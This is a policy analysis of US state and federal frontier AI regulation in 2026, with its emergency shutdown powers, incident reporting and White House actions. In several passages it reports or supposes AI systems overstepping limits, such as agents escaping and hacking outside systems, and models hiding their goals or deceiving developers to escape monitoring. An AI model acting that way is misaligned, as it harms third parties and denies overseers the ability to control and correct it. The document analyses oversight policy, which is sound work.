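Turning a promise into a legal duty still has some value. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so a company that had promised in it to pause at a certain level of danger could no longer quietly ignore that promise. But the company could change the promise, because the law lets it alter its framework and publish the new version, with a justification, up to 30 days later. The law may also discourage precise promises, since a vague framework is much harder to break.

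The sceptics are mostly right about the American laws as they stand. Reports and audits take money and staff time, but the laws don't require a developer to delay a model it considers ready, so complying would not reduce its lead time. A government content to let companies race could pass all of these laws, so their existence does little to distinguish Plan C from Plan D.

The direction of change is better evidence, and it slightly favours Plan C. Politicians reopened the question of shutdown powers after the July hack, which they would have had little reason to do if the laws were only a way to look busy. The timing also fits Friedman's view that crises change what is politically possible, since the strongest proposals followed an incident that people noticed. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will influence AI governance elsewhere in the United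 States and abroad. If so, how the state handles Newsom's proposals in 2027 is a more informative test than anything in SB 53.

### How the laws would work under Plan C

Suppose a leading company is six months ahead of its rivals, its AIs do most of its research, and a safety team finds signs that the newest model is hiding its goals. Under Plan C, the company would use much of that lead to try to understand the problem.

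Under **SB 53**, if the model deceived the company to escape monitoring, and this materially raised the risk of catastrophe, the company would have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Deception in a test designed to provoke it wouldn't count. This reporting rule is the most useful part of the law for misalignment, since it could alert the state before anyone was hurt. The state could then pass the report to the governor or the federal government, but it couldn't order a pause under SB 53. The quarterly summaries of internal risks would come too slowly to be much help, because a great deal can happen in three months of automated research. The company may also choose a different reasonable schedule.

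Under the **RAISE Act**, the company would have to report the same information within 72 hours, and the new office might already have made rules requiring more frequent reports. The original version might have let the attorney general ask a court to stop an AI system from working on its successor, because it defined deployment to include a company's own use of a model. It made exceptions for development and testing, though, and the company would have argued that this work was development. The final version counts a model as deployed only once outsiders can use it.

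A yearly audit under Illinois' law would probably happen after the lead had gone. An earlier audit could have helped if the auditor had found that the company's monitoring didn't match its framework and the company had fixed it.

The **EU** could do the most of the three, but its law applies to companies that put models on the European market, as the scope clause in the text marked up by Osborne Clarke shows. It is doubtful how far the law reaches a model that a company uses only inside its American data centres. If the EU ordered a recall, the company would lose European customers, but its research need not slow down and might even speed up a little, because the computing power that had served those customers would be free. An order to reduce risks before release would be more useful, especially if the company wanted European revenue soon and applied the same safeguards everywhere.

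The hardest part of Plan C is slowing internal research while a rival is close behind, and none of the four laws gives an authority a clear way to do this. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would provide one if the legislature passed it and the state was willing to use it. Companies could still try to move the work elsewhere, so California might lose jobs without the cap slowing anyone down.

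## Bills in the US Congress and the attempts to override state AI laws

California may give itself the power to shut down a frontier model in 2027, but a single clause in a federal law could take that power away. As of early December 2026, Congress has refused to pass such a clause, but it has also passed no frontier AI law of its own. In 2025 Congress mostly argued about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI, but by September 2026 the Republican leader of the Senate was negotiating over a federal power to block a model's release.

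### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. It offered no federal rules in their place. In the Senate, Texas Republican Ted Cruz tied the ban to broadband funding so that it could stay in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the ban entirely. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

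The 99 votes to strike the ban overstate the opposition to it. Cruz himself voted to strike it after the compromise collapsed, and a senator who expects to lose has little reason to go on record against child safety laws. Blackburn's objections concerned children and musicians rather than loss of control over AI. The vote shows that the Senate would not override state AI laws without something in return, but not that 99 senators would defend those laws.

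Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, so that opponents would have to vote against the whole defence budget to stop it. Republican leaders still left it out. This is probably better evidence of political will for AI safety than the 99 to 1 vote, because the leaders couldn't get preemption even into a bill that is very hard to vote down.

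### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose leftover money from a $42 billion broadband programme. He also asked for a legislative proposal to set one national standard.

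An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the government has to persuade a court that the law unconstitutionally interferes with interstate commerce or conflicts with federal law. No federal frontier AI law exists for SB 53 or the RAISE Act to conflict with. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

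The states that mattered most passed new AI laws or kept existing ones despite the threats. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, Illinois enacted its audit law in July, and California's law is still in force. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warnings.

The order may have worked better in Republican states, whose legislators have more to lose by defying a Republican president. In February 2026 the White House told legislators in Utah that it opposed an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, and the bill failed. Other legislators may have dropped their plans before writing anything down, so we can't work out how many laws the order prevented by counting the ones that states passed.

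This attempt to strike down safety rules is a sign of Plan D, but because it mostly failed, it is better evidence of the White House's aims than of the conditions frontier developers will face in 2028.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

After the 99 to 1 vote, supporters of preemption had to offer something in return. Their offers improved after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking ability alarmed the administration. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate from that point. Members of Congress introduced another round of bills in response to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July.

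| Proposal | Applies to | Main duties | Power over a model | State laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, R; Blumenthal, D), September 2025 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Take part in a federal testing programme | Developers that refuse testing may not release the model | No override | Sponsors were seeking a vote in September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, draft (Obernolte, R; Trahan, D), June 2026 | Full duties for developers with revenue over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework; undergo audits | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Sponsors introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act |
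| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte, Trahan and four others), July 2026 | Models over 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger developers | Framework, audits and incident reports; licensed verifiers for the biggest developers | The Commerce Secretary may suspend a model's development, release or internal use | Overrides laws on three subjects, with no end date | Referred to two House committees on 23 July |
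| Senate draft (Thune, R; Cruz, R; Klobuchar, D), September 2026 | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | The government may block the release of certain unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | No text public in mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Frontier models | Evaluation by outside bodies that need no licence | The government must first prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Overrides some state laws | Politico published it on 16 October |

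The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the simplest design. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing a model, but a poor result would not automatically block the release. The bill also would not override state AI laws, which may be one reason it has so little industry support. A year after introducing it, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

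The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is much wider in scope. It opens with frontier AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It runs to 269 pages because the sponsors added measures on the workforce and on sharing information about cyber threats. The bill's requirements for frontier AI closely follow the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

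So the draft would mostly have turned existing state duties into federal ones. Trahan's office preferred to call this "federalizing" the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the text does not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could still have enforced the new federal duties. The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and the sponsors mentioned no federal duty to replace it.

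### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal. It came seven weeks after the June draft, and *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the core of that draft without the parts that seemed designed to attract votes. The sponsors' release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), names six sponsors, three from each party.

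The bill divides developers into three groups. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI over the past three years, must also follow a published framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent, must hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

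These thresholds narrow the revenue gap in the state laws but don't close it, since a company that spent $20 billion on training and sold almost nothing would still be exempt from the framework and the audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows the official in charge to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. If better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

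The definition of an incident is broader than California's. Loss of control of a model counts even if no one is killed or injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

A verifier has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange standard for takeover risk because the bill sets no ceiling on the risk. A verifier who expects AI to cure most diseases could accept quite a high chance of disaster and still find that the benefits outweigh it. The judgment would depend heavily on the verifiers' own views and on the official who licenses them.

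The emergency power is the most important provision for Greenblatt's Plan C. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including its development and its use inside the company. No authority clearly has that power over internal work today. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary makes a new finding. A provisional order, a final order and one 90-day renewal could therefore hold up a model for 225 days, which covers most of the two to nine months of lead in Plan C. Violating an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for ten years.

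Suppose again that a leading company's newest model seems to be hiding its goals. The verifier, which has access to unredacted records, would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours of deciding the risk was imminent. Except on constitutional grounds, the company couldn't challenge a provisional order in court before the final order, and suing over the final order wouldn't suspend it. As written, this process is fast enough to matter even when AI systems do most of the research.

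The word "imminent" is hard to apply in practice because signs of misalignment are usually ambiguous, and a model that behaves well until it has a better opportunity to act may give no warning that danger is close. The Secretary also only has to consider a referral, and may ignore the technical official's advice on it. An administration that wanted companies to race could legally leave the power unused.

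The act would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but if the Secretary's orders proved too narrow, it could also prevent a president in 2029 from using older emergency powers instead.

The act's preemption clause covers safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), says the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. States could still protect minors and apply general laws to AI companies. The clause doesn't list the emergency shutdown or the cap on recursive self-improvement that California is considering, so these might not be preempted, although companies would certainly argue that they are. It would clearly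 cover California's proposed independent testing.

The act's timing is a defect because state duties would lapse on the day it took effect, while large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and arrange an audit. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that delayed preemption until the federal rules were working.

### Who has to go to court

On the same day as the FRONTIER Act, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a House bill to create a second emergency power, the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The requirement to maintain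 this ability is useful under almost any plan, because developers can't obey an order to stop if they don't know how to carry it out.

The Senate draft would also let the government block the release of a model, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on Rozen's reporting for Reuters. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Because the power concerns release, it might not reach a model that a company used only for its own research.

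Anthropic's draft lets the model keep running until the government convinces a judge to stop it, whereas the FRONTIER Act stops the model unless the company persuades the government or a court to let it continue. Weeks of litigation under Anthropic's draft could use up much of a short lead. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and that Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

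Mandatory testing can also be weaker than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI must test every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so an understaffed CAISI could leave models untested. The institute also points out that with only about five frontier developers, a government testing body might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. This is also a fair objection to the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers.

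A group of House proposals from late November would keep stronger state laws in place. One is the SAFE AI Act, which the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy outlined on 19 November in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An outline commits its sponsors to less than a bill does, but Maloy's sponsorship suggests that some Republicans also support the states' powers.

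### Why the bills stall

Committees and party leaders decide which bills get a vote, and most bills never get one. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it arrived, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Cruz, whose committee handles AI in the Senate, cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. Bills can also stall after a committee approves them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

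That week the House passed a bill about the energy costs of data centres. The Senate had already passed a bill in January that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Both are reasonable bills about harms that voters can see, but neither would slow a frontier developer. The midterm campaign followed the same pattern.

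September was the best opportunity so far to pass a bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill within about a week. Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed safeguards. Nothing became law, even though public alarm that frightens both parties seven weeks before an election should be close to ideal for passing a bill, if there is one everyone can accept.

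No such bill existed, mainly because of preemption. Most of the industry wants a single national law and safety groups want binding rules, so the obvious deal is a national law with binding rules, but neither side needs it. The companies can easily comply with the present state laws, which require little. Safety groups can wait because states keep adding duties, and each new one makes a national law more attractive to the companies. Preemption with no end date would permanently give up that leverage, which explains why some groups reject even a bill whose safety rules they like.

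The safety movement disagrees about how much preemption of state laws to accept in exchange for federal safety rules. Bullock called the June draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed but judged it "net-negative" because of its sweeping preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed its attention to loss of control but opposed it for the same reason. Brad Carson, who leads both Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Public First, called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state.

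The FRONTIER Act won over some critics but not others. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised its narrower preemption and stronger audits in a statement on Capitol Releases. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation called it the most promising proposal to date because it leaves technical standards to verifiers who can update them. ARI objected that preemption would start immediately while the market for verifiers would take years to develop, and that companies would still decide whether to release dangerous models. ARI is right on the last point about ordinary releases, but it overlooks the emergency orders.

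In September a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies set out its minimum terms in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI (2026)). It asked for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states may exceed. The FRONTIER Act meets the demand for evaluations and perhaps half of the demand for standards. A senator probably can't satisfy both this coalition and the industry, because the industry wants to bar states from going further than federal law.

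The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour. A company can sincerely support "a federal standard" in principle and still object to every specific proposal. It loses little by objecting, since delay leaves weaker rules in place.

Finally, the president can veto any bill that Congress passes. In June, Trump chose voluntary reviews of new frontier models, and a compulsory system would go well beyond that. The prospect of a veto can weaken Republican support even before a vote, because Republicans have little reason to anger their own president over a bill that won't become law.

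### The Congress that meets in January 2027

All these bills expire when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Overriding state AI laws without offering anything in return already failed under Republicans and now looks very unlikely to pass. A Democratic majority could also hold votes on safety bills that Republican leaders never scheduled.

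AI has become an issue in the Senate Democrats' leadership contest. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI regulation with independent evaluation and clear rules for companies (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026)). He also wants the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement. Van Hollen replied with a plan for compulsory independent evaluation and liability for developers (Giella (2026), *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Two years ago it would have been odd for a candidate to use AI safety policy to win over Senate colleagues, and these colleagues will vote on the bills.

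Senate Democrats are still debating how to establish AI guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). They also disagree about who should be in charge. Hickenlooper proposes a Senate select committee, whereas Van Hollen prefers a bipartisan joint committee and more oversight by the existing committees. A new committee could build expertise that Congress badly lacks, but it could also spend the first half of 2027 arguing with older committees over its powers.

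The number of votes available in Congress has changed less than the political mood. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. They would then need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster, and at least 11 to reach the 67 needed to override a veto. The Senate draft shows that some Republicans are willing to negotiate over strong powers, but Thune and Cruz did so as part of a deal that included preemption of state AI laws. Democrats may have to offer some preemption again, and Trahan, a Democrat, has already put her name to two versions of it.

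Subpoenas don't need the president's signature, so investigations may come before legislation. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries that lawmakers have promised, which cover AI companies, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has promised to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and what he calls corrupt abuse of power by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the Commerce Secretary. Democrats may not want Lutnick to have that power while they are investigating him, even though the law would outlast his time in office.

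Hearings could make companies disclose incidents and safety decisions that state law keeps confidential. Congress could also hold hearings instead of passing laws. Hickenlooper describes the next two years as an "audition" before the presidential election, and a party trying to impress voters can gain as much from a bill that Trump vetoes as from a compromise he signs. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. That seems about right for 2027, though the federal standard is less certain than the tougher oversight.

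### What the lack of a law shows

Very few bills in any Congress become law, so the failure of one AI bill is almost no evidence of weak political will, though the failure of all of them is slightly stronger evidence. Congress passed its main pandemic relief law in March 2020, about two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. More than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, it has passed no frontier AI law. Its leaders evidently don't yet regard loss of control over AI as a comparable emergency.

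The lack of a federal statute so far does little to separate Plan C from Plan D. A government that will impose a short delay in 2029 could easily still be arguing over bills in 2026. Suppose the chance of having no federal statute by now is 70% if the regulatory form of Plan C is coming, and 90% if Plan D is. Odds of 1 to 4 for Plan C would then fall only to about 1 to 5. Both percentages are guesses, but figures that would move the odds much further are hard to defend.

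The contents of the bills, however, are modest evidence of political will for AI safety. In September 2025, two well-known members who were already critics of the industry sponsored an enforceable ban on releasing untested models. A year later, members close to their party leaders were negotiating over powers to stop a model, and one House bill covered research inside the companies. Some of those members would accept a real burden on the industry, at least in an emergency.

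But similar provisions in California and New York did not get past the governors. No committee has yet voted on the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, and no company with a finished model has yet threatened to move abroad over them. The orders also apply only when catastrophe is imminent, so even if they become law unchanged, they offer very little support for Plans A and S, which require governments to slow AI down before anyone can show that a particular model is about to cause a disaster.

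## The White House and federal agencies: deregulation and intervention

Congress has not yet given the president a power to stop dangerous AI models, but in June 2026 the Trump administration used an existing power to stop two. The Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about its newest models, and within hours Anthropic had switched them off for all customers worldwide. The administration had spent 2025 removing AI rules, so its conduct in 2026 is the best available test of how quickly political will can rise. It rose within weeks, but mostly over hacking and foreign access, and the administration was already loosening its strictest measure after two weeks.

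### The starting point in 2025

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, according to Mondaq. The order had required companies to notify the government before training the largest models and to share the results of their safety tests. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* notes that companies did not have to hand over the models themselves. The order gave officials no power to delay a release, so revoking it mainly reduced what the government would know about new models. Three days later, Trump told agencies to remove other obstacles to American leadership in AI.

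*America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, repeated the White House's call for less regulation but also backed some safety work. It called for research into how models work inside and how to control them, and for government testing of frontier models for national security risks. It also proposed that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, but such screening was still not compulsory by mid-2026. The order against state AI laws followed in December 2025.

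The government's testing body also survived, under a new name. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute, set up under Biden, into CAISI. Its budget has always been small. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in 2024, less than Public First later spent on one congressional primary. CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements, mainly to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024, under Biden. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

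The administration had never given up on testing, so some of what it did in 2026 might have happened without a scare. But in 2025 it had shown no interest in making a company wait.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

That changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Officials learned that the model was very good at finding software flaws that attackers could use to break into sensitive systems. At first Anthropic and the administration tried to restrict access, but experts soon realised that other companies had similar models or would shortly, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

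The White House drafted an order with a 90-day review of new models, but Trump cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it was due to take place on 21 May. According to R&D World, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had called him to argue that the review would slow American companies in their competition with China. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some officials wanted a compulsory review, but Sacks secured a voluntary 30-day one. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the shelved and signed versions nearly identical, but the review, whose length was the most important part for anyone interested in a slowdown, became two thirds shorter.

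Trump signed the new version on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials 60 days to set up two things:

- A classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which ones are "covered frontier models".
- A voluntary framework for those models. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners, and the two sides choose those partners together.

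The order expressly rules out using this section to require a licence or approval for new models. Most of the rest of the order concerns cyber defence, including a clearinghouse where government and industry find and patch software flaws, and better security tools for rural hospitals and community banks.

These are sensible responses to Mythos, but the order doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework. The order also puts the NSA, the Treasury and Homeland Security in charge. They only consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI has spent two years testing models for a wider set of dangers.

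Crowell & Moring's lawyers call Trump's order the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market to date, and say it goes beyond Biden's because the government now asks for the models themselves. Trump's order is broader, but companies can decline the request, whereas Biden's required them to report.

### The letter about Fable and Mythos

It soon became less clear how free they were to decline. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from Lutnick, who cited national security powers and told it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports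 that Anthropic shut both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

The trigger was a finding by Amazon researchers that they could use Fable 5 to get information about how to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic answered that other models, including its own older Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerability. It called the letter a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. If Anthropic was right, officials had no clear line between the models they stopped and the ones they left alone, which is worrying for any plan that requires the government to decide quickly which models are too dangerous.

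The Associated Press story carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) describes this as the most significant step the US government had yet taken to restrict access to advanced models. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that the pause safety experts had long called for may have come, unexpectedly, from the White House. "Pause" is too strong, because Anthropic could still train its next model. But the letter kept the many foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff from working with its best models, and some of those employees presumably worked on safety. Lutnick had restricted a developer's internal research, which none of the state laws clearly allows, though he did it to keep the technology in American hands.

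Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on 26 June, letting Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. He cited "significant progress" in their negotiations. Fable 5 later returned too, and Anthropic released a stronger version, Fable 5.2, in November.

OpenAI faced similar pressure at the end of June. It limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved some of them individually, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Five Democratic senators then wrote to the White House to ask what standards it was using. They objected to shifting, case-by-case instructions and wanted a public framework in law.

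### A secret framework and a public accord

Officials announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. They would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House the next day to review it. The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

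Publishing the hacking test could help attackers, which is a good reason to keep it classified. Hiding the terms that companies have agreed to is harder to justify. Without seeing those terms, outsiders can't tell whether any company has refused a review, or whether a review has ever delayed a model.

One detail that became public is that the framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption is odd as security policy, because Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It makes more sense if officials mainly wanted to avoid burdening American companies that give their models away.

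Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that the framework is voluntary in practice. She said that companies cannot refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The Fable letter supports her view, since it came only ten days after Trump said that approval would not be compulsory.

By August, following OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, Anthropic had confirmed that its own agents had also broken into outside systems during tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute had warned of unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks by leading models. The White House's main response was a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September.

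This accord is the administration's first measure in 2026 to deal directly with misalignment. The companies promised internal controls to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, and a board committee to review how those controls perform. They also promised to try to stop their models from hacking systems in unintended ways, and to let independent auditors assess whether the models work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

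Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It does not oblige anyone to delay a model. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

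On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", whose members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline. It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

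Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. Self-regulation can be effective when membership is mandatory and a government agency supervises it. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, supervises an industry body that American stockbrokers must join and that can fine and expel them. The AI accord provides for neither mandatory membership nor government supervision.

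### Power used for other purposes

The administration has also used its power over AI companies in ways that have little to do with safety, or that work against it. In March 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company had refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

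The Pentagon had a serious argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its armed forces fight. But the dispute also showed other developers that keeping a safety restriction can be expensive when the government objects. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a national security memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June. In it he told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The Arms Control Association adds that agencies must end AI programmes that contain unauthorised conditions set by companies.

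Better protection against model theft would help under almost any plan, because theft eliminates a lead. The rest closely resembles the military partnership in Kokotajlo's Plan D.

The same day, Trump said his team would look into having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. This would also increase the government's power over the companies without requiring them to slow down.

The FTC's inquiry is harder to classify. The commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

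A subpoena can uncover facts that a company would not volunteer, and the commission can act against a developer that deceived customers about its safeguards. Anthropic evidently takes the inquiry seriously, since it said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. But consumer law is poorly suited to preventing an AI takeover, because a misaligned model could serve customers well until it was too late to stop it.

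The table compares the measures by the danger they address.

| Measure | Main danger covered | Compulsory? | Delay to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | No | None required |
| June order and framework | Cyberattacks | No | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Cyberattacks, foreign access | Yes | Two weeks before the first approved users got Mythos 5 back |
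| September accord | Misalignment, especially hacking by the models themselves | No | None required |
| FTC inquiry | Deception of consumers and harm to them | Yes, for documents and testimony | None so far |

### How fast political will rose, and how long it lasted

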